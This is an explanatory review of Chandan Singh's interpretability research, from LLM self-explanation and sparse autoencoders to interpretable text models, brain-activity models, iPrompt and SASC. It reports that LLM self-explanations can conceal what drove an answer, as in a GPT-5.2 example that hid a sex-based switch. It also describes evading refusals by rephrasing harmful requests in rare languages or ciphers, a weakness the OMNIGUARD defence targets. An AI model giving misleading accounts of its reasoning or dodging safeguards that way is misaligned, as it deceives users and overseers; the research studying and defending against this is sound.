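# Chandan Singh on using language models to explain models and data

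## Who is Chandan Singh, and how does he think language models change interpretability?

Chandan Singh is a senior researcher at Microsoft Research who works on interpretability, the part of machine learning that tries to make models, and the patterns they find in data, understandable to people. Much of the field now tries to explain large language models. Singh agrees that they need explaining, and argues that they should also be used to help explain datasets, other models, and even recordings of brain activity.

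Singh did his PhD at UC Berkeley under the statistician Bin Yu. He describes it on his Microsoft page as work with scientists and doctors on interpretations for their fields, and his thesis, *Useful interpretability for real-world machine learning*, uses cases from cosmology, cell biology and medicine. His early papers include several on neurons and one that forecasts COVID-19 deaths by US county. At Microsoft he has built readable models for text and, with the Huth lab at the University of Texas at Austin, studied how the brain represents language. He nearly always publishes with co-authors, most often his colleague Jianfeng Gao. Microsoft's list of his publications includes three papers from NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's main conferences.

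A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text that can process and produce language. It converts a piece of text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and produces its output through a very long series of calculations on such lists. Nobody can tell from those numbers why the model gave a particular answer. With an interpretable model, a person can follow the whole calculation. A linear model, which is a common kind, might score a film review by adding two points for "great", subtracting three for "boring" and adding one for "not bad". ("Not bad" is an ngram, a run of n consecutive words, here two.) A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether "great" occurs in the review, and the answers determine which branches to follow to a prediction.

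Models too complex to read can be explained post hoc. *The crucial role of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in improving health care* defines post hoc explanation as any method that explains a model after its training. Such an explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does, and it can sound sensible without being faithful. When an LLM writes the explanation, it may also hallucinate, which means producing a fluent statement that is wrong or has no basis in the evidence. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, count hallucination among the problems that keep LLMs out of work where safety matters.

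### What counts as relevant knowledge

In 2019 W. James Murdoch and Singh, with Karl Kumbier, Reza Abbasi-Asl and Bin Yu, defined interpretable machine learning in the journal *PNAS* as, roughly, extracting relevant knowledge from a model about relationships that the data contain or that the model has learned. *Mapping of machine learning approaches for description, prediction, and causal inference* lists the three criteria that go with this definition: predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevancy. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well the explanation fits the model, which is close to what other researchers call faithfulness. Relevancy depends on the human audience.

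Five years later, Singh and his Microsoft Research colleagues Jeevana Priya Inala, Michel Galley, Rich Caruana and Jianfeng Gao adapted the definition in a position paper, *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024). They only replaced the machine-learning model with an LLM, but they stress that the new wording covers both interpreting an LLM and using an LLM to interpret something else. Most of their argument builds on this distinction.

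Both versions depend on what counts as "relevant". A programmer who gets code from an LLM mostly wants an explanation that helps fit it into an existing program quickly, while a doctor who gets a diagnosis from an LLM wants to know whether to trust it. A list of the input words that mattered most could show the doctor that the model had relied on something silly, such as the name of the hospital, but it would probably not help the programmer. On this view, it makes little sense to call an explanation good without saying who will use it and for what.

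### The argument of the position paper

Older post hoc methods gave users limited information. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the parts of an input that affected the output, and the user has to work out the rest. With an LLM, the user can ask a question, such as why it did not answer (A), and get a reply in sentences. Singh and colleagues expect plain language to convey more complicated patterns than highlighted words can. The user can also ask for more or less detail, and the same interface might help with material that people cannot read directly, such as DNA sequences.

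Singh and colleagues also see an opportunity in interaction. A user can ask follow-up questions or try related examples, and if the explanation consists of many separate LLM calls, someone can check each call. The evidence here is thin. They cite interviews in which decision-makers, including doctors and policymakers, strongly preferred explanation by dialogue, but elsewhere in the paper they warn that people's opinions of explanations may not translate into better results.

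The first challenge they list is hallucination. An explanation written in free prose can stray from the evidence much more easily than a table of weights can. The other is that LLMs are huge and opaque. No person can inspect tens or hundreds of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and companies offer many models only through an interface that hides them, which rules out any method that requires access to a model's internals.

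The paper then divides the field in two. Researchers may want to explain an LLM, either one of its answers or the whole model, to audit its performance, fairness or alignment. Or they may want to use an LLM to explain a dataset. An LLM can identify surprising shapes in the curves of a generalized additive model (an interpretable model with one curve per feature), help fit a linear model or a tree to text, as in Singh's Aug-imodels, or propose a sentence that describes the data, as in his iPrompt. The paper notes that people in science often want a trustworthy interpretation and have no plan to deploy an LLM.

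The paper's discussion of explaining datasets is more distinctive than its discussion of explaining LLMs, but it is easy to overlook. Atakishiyev and colleagues' summary of the paper includes only its scheme for explaining LLMs. Mistakes are also easier to catch in explanations of datasets, because anyone can check a claimed pattern against new data, while there is no such check for an LLM's account of its own reasoning.

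Singh and colleagues name three research priorities: reliable explanations, using dataset explanation to discover new knowledge, and interactive explanation. Reliability comes first because, by their account, unreliability limits every LLM explanation. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change the substance of the explanation.

Singh and his coauthors think the best way to evaluate an explanation is to give it to people doing a real task and see whether the outcome improves. They consider ratings a poor substitute. A meta-analysis they cite found that explanations in such settings ranged from completely unhelpful to very useful. Because human studies take time, they also accept automatic measures, but they warn that an LLM used as a judge may favour its own output. If an explanation helps someone improve the model, they count that as strong evidence for it too.

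The paper ends with a bolder claim, that LLMs may soon offer "the holy grail of interpretability", meaning explanations that reliably convey extremely complex information to everyone. The body of the paper does not come close to showing this.

### Whether a model can explain itself

The position paper itself cites evidence that LLM explanations can be unreliable. In one study, LLMs gave explanations that seemed correct but were inconsistent with the same models' answers to related questions. In another, explanations did not always imply the predictions they came with, even on simple tasks.

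Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) tested for this kind of inconsistency in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*. In their example, Llama 2, an LLM from Meta, rejects a candidate for a senior software job. The researchers ask it for the smallest edit to the résumé that would change its answer to yes, and it replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. They then submit the edited résumé in a new session. If the answer is now yes, the explanation was consistent with the model's behaviour. Across four datasets, the results depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. For the largest Llama 2, explanations of this type passed the test only on film reviews. The researchers concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

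A newer test gives them more credit. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation of one answer should help an observer to predict the next. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions with two possible answers, most of them drawn from real records: does this patient have heart disease, will this employee leave? For each question they found a similar one, in most of the datasets a record that differed in at most two features. Five LLMs then had to predict the first model's answer to the similar question, once without its explanation of the original answer and once with it. The score, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

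NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

Here A is the accuracy of the predictions. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, NSG is 0.10/0.30, so the explanation has removed a third of the errors. Every model scored between 11% and 37%. Accuracy itself rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points.

Mayne and colleagues also tried explanations by a different model that had given the same answer. These helped less, even when the other model was stronger, and they infer that LLMs have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. This counts in favour of asking a model to explain its own logic.

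The same study gives a reason to hesitate before relying on the reply. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it kept straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 kept straight on, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved. The men died both times, but nothing in the explanation suggested that sex affected the choice.

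Training can make a model's explanations of its answers more faithful, within limits. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions and recorded whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion. For example, if a question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late to finish a colleague's report, adding "secretly" may change the model's guess at Jordan's motive from helpfulness to taking credit. A faithful explanation must then mention "secretly". In two models with 8 billion parameters, the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation started near zero. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model whenever the two agreed raised the correlation to as much as 0.664.

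The improvement carried over to new datasets but only weakly, if at all, to a new kind of insertion. The researchers also tried a different training method, teaching models to predict whether an insertion would change their own answer. The models became fairly good at this, but oddly, their explanations still mostly failed to mention the insertions that mattered, so predicting an insertion's effect and reporting it seem to be separate skills here. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) also found gains from training, mainly with one-word explanations.

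Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, also doubt the tests used to check explanations. A common test deletes the words that an explanation names and looks for a change in the answer, but an LLM may still predict a text's sentiment after all its sentiment-bearing words are deleted. Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to ask whether people can act well on an explanation, which is close to Singh's test by real outcomes. They add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so faithfulness is still necessary.

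All of this weakens the part of Singh's case that rests on conversation with a model about itself, but mostly doesn't affect the part about explaining datasets. An LLM's reply to "Can you explain your logic?" carries information about the model, but a user can't tell from the reply alone whether it is misleading. Changing the input and running the model again gives the user a chance to find out, so interactive explanation is much more useful if it includes that.

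### Looking inside the model

The other route is to study the model's internals rather than rely on its own account. In *LLMs & Interpretability*, a set of talk slides that cites work from 2025, Singh asks whether interpretation methods can reliably help to steer, edit, prune or otherwise improve a model. Below the question he cautions that "Prompting is a very strong baseline", meaning that a method that works on the model's internals has to do better than telling the model what to do.

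The slides go on to critiques of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Single neurons in an LLM tend to respond to several unrelated concepts, apparently because the model packs more concepts into its internal lists of numbers than the lists have places. An SAE is a second, shallow network that tries to unpack them. It turns an internal list x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from z. Training minimises

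‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where x̂ is the rebuilt list, ‖z‖₀ is the number of entries in z that are not zero, and λ sets the price of each. An entry of z is known as a feature. With luck it responds to a single concept, say baseball, and forcing it to a high value while the LLM runs should push the text towards baseball.

On one slide, Singh lists three papers under "SAE critiques". Judging by their titles, one reports that SAEs can interpret transformers (the type of network behind LLMs) with random, untrained weights, and another that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Singh doesn't say whether he agrees with them. He comes closest to giving an opinion when he remarks that rewriting a model's output as a sum of SAE contributions makes things "seem interpretable".

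The third paper, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), compared ways of steering two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and 9B, towards 500 concepts. An LLM judge rated each text from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, how fluent it was and how well it followed the instruction, and the score was the harmonic mean of these ratings. Prompting averaged 0.894 and SAEs 0.165. SAEs were also weak at detecting whether a text contained a concept, scoring 0.695 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a method using word counts alone scored 0.914.

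Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels that an automatic pipeline attached to the SAE features. Their evidence for this is mixed, because choosing features with the help of labelled examples raised detection sharply, to 0.917, but did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got better results with SAEs. They matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, dropped features with little effect on the model's output, and tuned the steering strength for each one. SAEs then came close to LoRA, a form of further training that takes relatively little compute. Keeping only the best matches probably made this an easier test than AxBench, and prompting still did best. Jørgensen and Hansen reasonably object that prompting has an advantage because LLMs are trained to follow instructions, but that advantage is a reason to use prompting if the goal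 is just to control the output. Singh's caution is justified for steering, at least on models of this size.

### Safety and alignment

Singh has written about safety mostly as a reason to do interpretability. In the position paper, he and his co-authors say that not being able to interpret LLMs has held back their use in medicine and raised issues of regulation, safety and alignment. They recommend explaining whole models to audit them for bias, privacy and safety. *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, an anonymous journal submission marked "Under review", has nearly identical text. Its added broader impact statement says that opaque LLMs can cause significant harm, that interpretability can help people use them safely, and that the same tools could help somebody improve a model used for harmful purposes.

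*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025), with Singh as last author, presents a safeguard for a known weakness: a model that would refuse a harmful request in English may answer it in a rarer language, in a cipher, or as an image or audio clip. The researchers find the layer of the LLM where a sentence and its translation have the most similar embeddings, compared with unrelated sentences, and train a small classifier on that layer to recognise harmful prompts. The classifier was right about 86% of the time across 53 natural languages and 73% across 20 ciphers. It adds almost no computation because it reuses embeddings that the LLM already produces, but it needs access to the model's internals. The classifier is itself a neural network with two hidden layers, so the method applies interpretability research without producing an explanation that people can read.

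In the introduction, Verma and colleagues call safeguards critical against both present misuse and future harms from LLMs. This is the closest Singh comes to a general view of AI risk in these papers, and his Microsoft page and slides don't give a broader one.

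## How can a language model help to build a model that people can read?

Singh worked on interpretable models before LLMs could help with them. In 2021 he, Keyan Nasseri, Yan Shuo Tan, Tiffany Tang and Bin Yu published imodels, a free Python package of methods for fitting such models to data. It covers decision trees, rule lists (if-then rules that apply in a fixed order), rule sets and additive models. They all share the interface of scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning, in which the "fit" command learns a model from data and "predict" applies it. A programmer who already uses scikit-learn can swap an opaque model for a readable one by changing a line or two, and see how much accuracy they lose.

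### A sum of small trees

One of the package's own methods, FIGS (Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums), adds together the predictions of small decision trees to avoid the repetition that a single tree can require. Suppose an outcome rises by one point when X₁ is positive, and by another point when X₂ and X₃ are both positive. Two small trees can express this with three splits (questions). Tan, Singh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* that a single tree needs at least five, because it has to repeat the questions about X₂ and X₃ under both answers to the question about X₁. This repetition makes the tree harder to read and leaves fewer cases at the end of each branch, which makes the predictions less reliable.

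CART, the classic method for growing a tree, adds one split at a time and always picks the one that makes the resulting groups most uniform. FIGS does this with several trees at once. At each step it computes, for every case i, the part of the outcome yᵢ that the current trees f₁, f₂, … leave unexplained:

rᵢ = yᵢ − Σₖ fₖ(xᵢ)

It then considers a split at the end of every branch of every tree, as well as a split that would start a new tree, and makes the one with the largest

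Δ = Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² − Σ_left (rᵢ − r̄_left)² − Σ_right (rᵢ − r̄_right)²

where the first sum runs over the cases that reach that point, the other two run over the groups that the split creates, and r̄ is a group's mean. The user sets a limit on the total number of splits. To make a prediction, FIGS sends a case down every tree and adds up the values at the bottom.

With very few splits, FIGS was more accurate on average than the other readable methods that Tan and colleagues tried. On two of the larger datasets, about credit and reoffending, it beat a random forest of 100 trees with fewer than 15 splits. In the blog post *FIGS*, Singh, Tan and Yu (2022) advertised accuracy on the level of XGBoost, a popular opaque method, with the interpretability of a single tree. In the paper, however, the version that matches XGBoost averages the predictions of 100 FIGS models, which are too many for a person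 to read at once.

The researchers also used FIGS to write decision rules for emergency doctors from three sets of children's records. When a rule for neck injuries had to identify at least 96% of the injured children, the FIGS rule correctly cleared 24.2% of the others, and the CART rule cleared 1.5%. CART did better on brain injuries, where a rule had to identify at least 98% of the injured children. It cleared 2.1% of the others, and FIGS cleared 0.4%. Tan and colleagues say that the rules need to be validated on patients from outside these datasets before anyone uses them. *PNAS* published the final version of the paper in February 2025.

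### The case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for models of this kind. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, she urged people to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. She argued that a post hoc explanation can't match the model everywhere, because if it did, it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong about some cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

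Rudin also disputed the usual justification for opaque models, that they predict better. She argued that opaque and readable models often show no significant difference in accuracy on tables with meaningful columns, such as a defendant's age and number of previous arrests. If so, a court or hospital that buys an opaque model with an explanation attached takes a risk without getting better predictions. The FIGS results on credit and reoffending fit her claim.

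Text is the hard case for this argument because it doesn't come in meaningful columns. The usual readable model for text gives a weight to every ngram, and the number of possible ngrams grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000³, or 10¹², three-word ngrams. In *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training*, Singh, Askari and colleagues (2023) counted 39,597 of them in 2,313 sentences of financial news, and 91% occurred only once. A weight based on one sentence is mostly noise, and an ngram that never occurs in the training data gets no weight. Using single words avoids the problem but loses the difference between "bad" and "not bad".

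### Aug-Linear: one weight vector for every phrase

An LLM already has information about which phrases resemble each other. Singh, Armin Askari, Rich Caruana and Jianfeng Gao wanted to use that information while fitting a model and then discard the LLM. They call the result an Aug-imodel. Their linear version, Aug-Linear, takes four steps:

1. Extract the ngrams from each text, up to a length that cross-validation selects.
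2. Pass each ngram through the LLM separately, to get its embedding φ(xᵢ).
3. Add up the embeddings of all the ngrams in the text.
4. Fit one list of weights, w, that predicts the label from the sum.

The fitted model is

g(E[y]) = β + wᵀ Σ φ(xᵢ)

Here E[y] is the expected label, β is a constant, and g is a fixed function that converts a probability into a score without upper or lower limits. The length of w depends only on the length of the embeddings, so the number of weights to learn does not grow with the number of ngrams in the data.

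Multiplying a sum by w gives the same result as multiplying each term by w and then adding. Each ngram therefore contributes the same number, wᵀφ(xᵢ), in every text where it occurs. This contribution is fixed only because the LLM embeds each ngram separately. If the LLM processed the whole sentence at once, the embedding of "bad" would change with the words around it, and so would its contribution.

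In an invented example, each embedding has only two numbers, w is (2, −1), and β is 0. The text is "not bad", and the model uses one- and two-word ngrams.

| Ngram | Embedding | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| not | (−0.3, 0.2) | −0.8 |
| bad | (−0.5, 0.4) | −1.4 |
| not bad | (1.5, −0.2) | 3.2 |

The coefficients add up to 1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, that the text is positive. Once someone has computed the coefficients, they can store them in a dictionary and delete the LLM. Making a prediction then means looking up the relevant coefficients and adding them.

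Singh and colleagues tested Aug-Linear with BERT, a small Google LLM from 2018, on financial news, two sets of film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes and SST2) and tweets sorted by emotion. Of the other readable models, TF-IDF performed best on average. It uses ngram counts and gives more weight to rare ngrams. The last row of the table comes from an appendix to the 2022 preprint by Singh, Askari and colleagues, *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*.

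| Accuracy (%) | Financial news | Rotten Tomatoes | SST2 | Tweets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 84.9 | 75.9 | 83.4 | 89.2 | 83.4 |
| Aug-Linear | 92.8 | 81.6 | 86.9 | 89.5 | 87.7 |
| Fine-tuned BERT (opaque) | 98.0 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 93.6 | 92.9 |
| Aug-Linear, BERT not fine-tuned | 84.1 | 78.1 | 82.8 | 67.1 | 78.0 |

Aug-Linear closed a little under half of the gap between TF-IDF and BERT. In the main results, its embeddings came from a BERT that had been fine-tuned (trained further) on the same task. With an ordinary BERT (last row), Aug-Linear was roughly level with TF-IDF on three datasets and far behind on tweets. Fine-tuning alone wasn't enough either, because embeddings of single words from the fine-tuned BERT averaged only 83.0%. The gain needed both longer ngrams and an LLM that had learned the task, so Aug-Linear looks more like a useful way to copy much of a trained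 black box into a readable form than a way to borrow general knowledge.

The paper is unclear about how many classes the models had to tell apart. Singh and colleagues write that they ran Aug-Linear only on two-class data, yet they list three classes for the financial news and six for the tweets. According to a note in the preprint's appendix, the tree experiments used versions of these datasets cut down to two classes, and their results are not comparable with the main table. The statement about two-class data therefore probably refers to the tree experiments, and the accuracies above probably cover all the classes. Aug-Linear also beat GPT-J and, on average, GPT-3, but those comparisons date from around 2022 and gave the GPT models a prompt and no training on the task, so they don't show how Aug-Linear would do against a current LLM.

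The coefficients make sense to people. For one- and two-word phrases from film reviews, their rank correlation with human ratings was 0.63, compared with 0.39 for a model that learned a separate weight for each phrase. Aug-Linear can also compute a coefficient for a phrase that was not in the training data, if the LLM is still available to embed it. When Aug-Linear was trained on phrases of up to two words, its coefficients for three-word phrases had a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings, compared with 0.49 for a standard model trained directly on three-word phrases.

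Any single prediction from the resulting model is readable, and the coefficients are exact, so Rudin's objection to approximate explanations doesn't apply. But nobody will read the whole dictionary of coefficients, since Rotten Tomatoes alone contains 147,426 different three-word ngrams. A person can still inspect the largest entries or look up a suspicious one. The dictionary also doesn't explain why "not bad" has the coefficient it has, because that depends on BERT's embedding of the phrase.

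Singh and colleagues suggest that organisations that mainly care about cost use Aug-Linear when it is confident and BERT when it isn't. When Aug-Linear handled half of the texts, accuracy fell by about half a percentage point.

They also tried the method on brain data. An fMRI scanner measures activity in voxels, small cubes of brain tissue, and the task was to predict each voxel's activity from the words a person had just heard in a story. The data came from one subject with 95,556 voxels. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity on an unseen story was 0.062 for Aug-Linear and 0.053 for BERT. Both figures are low because they average over the whole brain, including areas that have little to do with language. In the voxel that Aug-Linear predicted best, the correlation was 0.76, and the phrases with the largest coefficients expressed questioning or disbelief, such as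 "are you sure" and "wow I never". One voxel in one person can support no more than a hypothesis, and Singh and colleagues present this finding as one for later experiments to test.

### Aug-Tree: an LLM that suggests synonyms

A decision tree for text can become too deep to read. If a split depends on whether a review contains "not good", it misses a review that says "awful". The tree then needs another split for "awful", another for "poor", and so on.

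Aug-Tree starts each split with the ngram that CART would choose. It then prompts GPT-3 for 100 similar phrases and tries adding them to the split one at a time. If a phrase makes the split separate the training data less well, Aug-Tree drops it. The final split might test whether the text contains any of "not good", "bad", "poor" or "dull". After training, the tree only has to search for phrases, so it doesn't need an LLM.

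Of about 83 distinct phrases that GPT-3 proposed for a typical split, only 0.8 on average survived screening, so many splits must have gained no new phrases. The chance that a single tree ranks a random positive text above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing, rose from 0.574 with CART to 0.680 with Aug-Tree on tweets, but only from 0.599 to 0.622 on Rotten Tomatoes. A single Aug-Tree classified 57% of SST2 reviews correctly, little better than guessing, while Aug-Linear classified 87% correctly. Trees can still catch combinations of words that are far apart in a sentence, which a sum over short ngrams can't. In the fMRI data, for example, Aug-Tree did better than Aug-Linear on two voxels whose responses seemed to depend on both "says" and either "me" or "you".

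In a NeurIPS 2025 paper on the generalized induction head, Eunji Kim, Singh and colleagues used a mechanism from LLMs instead of LLM embeddings. Their model predicts the next word by searching the preceding text for passages that match or resemble the latest words and checking what came next. A reader can therefore trace a prediction back to particular passages.

### Questions as features

A list of ngrams is little help to a scientist who wants to know whether a brain region responds to places, because there are so many ways to mention a place. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings for Language Neuroscience by Asking LLMs Questions* (NeurIPS 2024), Benara, Singh and colleagues replaced ngrams with yes-or-no questions. An LLM reads a short stretch of text and answers questions such as "Does the input mention time?", with yes recorded as 1 and no as 0. The answers form an embedding, which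 they call QA-Emb, and anyone can understand what each number in it means. A linear model then predicts a voxel's activity as a weighted sum of the answers.

GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, and two small open LLMs answered them for every run of ten words in more than 20 hours of podcast stories. Three people had listened to the stories in a scanner. On unseen stories, the correlation between predicted and measured brain activity averaged 0.116. This was 26% higher than with Eng1000, an older readable embedding with 985 features based on which words occur near each other. It was 5% higher than with BERT and 7% lower than with the best of several LLaMA models from Meta. In one subject, 29 questions gave a correlation of 0.122, compared with 0.118 for all 985 features of Eng1000.

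QA-Emb gives up the main advantage of an Aug-imodel, because it needs an LLM to answer its questions for every prediction. The training stories contain about 154,000 runs of ten words, so 674 questions require over 100 million answers from each LLM. Benara and colleagues avoided most of this computation by training a small model to give all 674 answers at once, and the average correlation fell only from 0.114 to 0.113.

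The other drawback is that part of the prediction is opaque again. People can inspect the weights, but the answers come from an LLM, and if it misinterprets a question, the weight on that question doesn't mean what it appears to mean. On 54 labelled datasets, the LLMs answered correctly about 80% to 82% of the time. They did worst at identifying mathematics research, because they also answered yes for papers from other fields that were full of numbers. Those texts were longer and harder than ten words of a podcast. A person can also easily catch such errors by reading the ten words and answering the question.

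### Thirty-five questions about the brain

Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, adapted the method to test theories. For example, they turned the theory that some brain areas respond to language about time into a question about whether a text mentions time. The theory gains support if the answers help to predict brain activity. The researchers collected 606 questions, some written by themselves and some by GPT-4, and used a statistical procedure to select the 35 that were reliably useful. These cover topics such as touch, places, numbers, planning, communication and beliefs.

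In the three original subjects, the 35 questions gave a correlation of 0.097, 13.9% better than Eng1000. The researchers then added five people who had played no part in choosing the questions. Across all eight subjects, the 35 questions beat the LLaMA embeddings by 12.0% with all the training data, and by 43.4% with only five stories, or about 75 minutes of listening.

An independent reviewer in *Open reviews* (2026) likes the study but doubts its striking claim that a model that fits on one page predicts better than a large LLM. LLaMA did clearly better in one of the three original subjects. In another, the question-based model lost its advantage when the comparison used all of the roughly 100,000 voxels, which the main analysis had compressed into 100 components. LLaMA also saw only ten words at a time, which the reviewer considers a handicap. The 43.4% improvement is a rise of only about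 0.01 in a very low correlation. And if the researchers chose the questions using all the training stories, the five-story test of performance with little data relied on more than those five stories.

The reviewer would accept that the questions perform on par with LLM embeddings and are easier to interpret. This reading is safer, especially as LLaMA had been ahead in 2024, and it is enough for Singh's purposes. A scientist who wants to describe what a region responds to has little reason to prefer thousands of unreadable numbers when 35 readable questions give the same accuracy.

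The claim about electrocorticography (ECoG) needs more qualification. ECoG uses electrodes on the surface of the brain and follows activity much faster than fMRI. In the abstract, Singh and colleagues write that the 35 questions outperform existing baselines on both fMRI and ECoG data, and Microsoft's *automated brain explanations*, a web page about the project, repeats this. But in the paper's results, the questions only roughly matched an LLM on ECoG, and only after the researchers added measurements of the sound. The reviewer notes that the questions alone were among the weakest models on ECoG.

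The model is linear, so each question also gives a map of the brain showing where a yes raises the predicted activity. The map for "Does the input mention a specific location?" has high values in three areas that neuroscientists already associate with places. For 27 questions, the researchers found a matching keyword in Neurosynth, a database that pools results from published brain scans, and 26 of the 27 maps correlated positively with the published ones. The average correlation was low, at 0.17, partly because the matches were loose. Maps from different people correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.30. When one subject returned to hear new stories written around the questions, the maps correlated with the new responses at 0.16 over the whole cortex and 0.43 in the best-predicted 1% of voxels.

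Singh and colleagues also asked experts to rate how important each question would be, and got 12 replies. The ratings agreed only weakly with the results (a correlation of 0.31, which could be due to chance). Questions about technical terms and cultural references predicted activity considerably better than the experts expected, and a readable model is useful for finding such surprises.

The reviewer's deeper complaint is that the 35 questions are convenient for people but may not match how the brain divides up language. Someone could mix the 35 answers into 35 new features that predict activity equally well, and every map would change. Some of the existing maps are already hard to interpret. Visual areas, for example, have positive weights for questions about texture and introspection, even though the people were only listening. An experiment with new stories about journeys can show that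 certain voxels respond to them, but it can't show by itself that those voxels represent "journey", since such stories also tend to contain places, movement and plans.

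## How can a language model explain a pattern, a neuron or a brain region, and how is the explanation tested?

An LLM can also write the explanation itself. Given some examples, it might propose that a dataset is about addition or that a neuron responds to sports. Because LLMs hallucinate, Singh's methods both propose explanations and test them against a dataset, a model or a living brain.

### A sentence that predicts the data

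Suppose a dataset contains pairs such as "2 5 → 7" and "3 1 → 4", and someone wants a sentence that describes the pattern. Singh, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *iPrompt*, treated this as a search for a good prompt. If "Add the inputs" is the right description, an LLM that gets it along with "2 5" should be more likely to answer 7. They look for the readable prompt s that maximises

Σᵢ log p(s, xᵢ, yᵢ)

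where p is the probability that the LLM assigns to example i, with input xᵢ and output yᵢ, when it is written out with the prompt.

iPrompt can't try every possible prompt, so it searches in a loop. It shows the LLM some examples and has it propose prompts, perhaps "Combine the numbers", "Sum in order" and "Return the output". It scores them on the data and keeps the best few. Then it cuts each one off at a random point, leaving "Combine the" or "Sum", and the LLM completes them in new ways. The loop repeats until the score stops improving.

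With GPT-J, an open LLM with 6 billion parameters, iPrompt's top answer was correct for 60% of the mathematical datasets, and for 37% and 28% of two collections of language tasks. When the researchers asked GPT-J for the pattern without the loop, it was correct between 1% and 3% of the time. The criterion was lenient, since an answer only had to contain a keyword such as "add" or "sum" to count as correct. For addition, iPrompt came up with "Create a function named 'sum". Many failures occurred on tasks that GPT-J could not do even with the right prompt, and a stronger LLM should have less trouble with those.

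The researchers also tried a scientific dataset with a known answer, a list of chemical compounds, some of them toxic. The top prompt mentioned toxicity in 67% of runs, but in none of the runs where the LLM proposed prompts without seeing the data.

A prompt can work well without explaining the data, though. One of iPrompt's prompts for financial news headlines was "The result was due to:", which contains no information about the headlines. Yet on GPT-3, iPrompt's prompts for financial news averaged 57.2% accuracy, compared with 39.6% for human-written prompts.

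### Summarize and Score

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, moved from datasets to text modules. A text module is any function that takes in text and returns one number, such as a neuron or a fitted model of a brain region. Their method, SASC (Summarize and Score), only needs to feed text to the module and read off the number:

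1. Run the three-word ngrams from a large body of text through the module, and rank them by its response.
2. Take 30 of the top 50 at random and ask a helper LLM, here GPT-3, what they have in common. This gives five candidate explanations.
3. For each candidate, have the helper write ten sentences that fit it and ten that do not.
4. Run these sentences through the module and keep the candidate with the highest explanation score.

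The score is

E[f(Text⁺) − f(Text⁻)] / σ

where f is the module, Text⁺ is the text that fits the explanation, Text⁻ is the text that does not, and σ is the standard deviation of the module's responses to the original body of text. In an invented example, the candidate is "food preparation". The module's mean response is 5.0 to sentences about preparing food and 2.0 to the others, and σ is 1.5. The score is (5.0 − 2.0)/1.5 = 2, so the fitting text raised the response by two standard deviations. If the helper had hallucinated a theme, sentences on that theme should do little to the module and the score should be near zero.

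To test how often SASC finds the right explanation, the researchers built 54 artificial modules, each responding to text that resembles a known phrase such as "related to math". They compared SASC with a version that summarises the top ngrams without the scoring step.

| Correct explanations | SASC | Without scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Ngrams from a relevant dataset | 88% | 75% |
| Ngrams from a random dataset | 67% | 54% |
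| Noise added to the module's responses | 68% | 46% |

Scoring helped most when the responses were noisy, which is encouraging for brain data. But the researchers built each of these modules from a short description, so a short correct description always exists, which may not be true of real neurons.

For a more realistic test, they applied SASC to BERT's "transformer factors", which earlier researchers had extracted from the model's internal numbers because the factors seemed easier to interpret than neurons. For factors that people had already described, SASC's explanation scored higher than the human one in 61% of cases, with a mean of 1.6σ against 1.0σ. This comparison favours SASC, because SASC picks its explanation by maximising the same score. Some of the human descriptions, such as "repetitive structure detector", would also be hard to turn into test sentences. SASC's explanation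 for that factor was "versions or translations".

Scores tended to fall in BERT's deeper layers, possibly because SASC works from ngrams and so misses patterns that depend on a long stretch of text or on a word's position. Singh and colleagues also say that SASC assumes a short description exists, and that it describes only what a module responds to most strongly.

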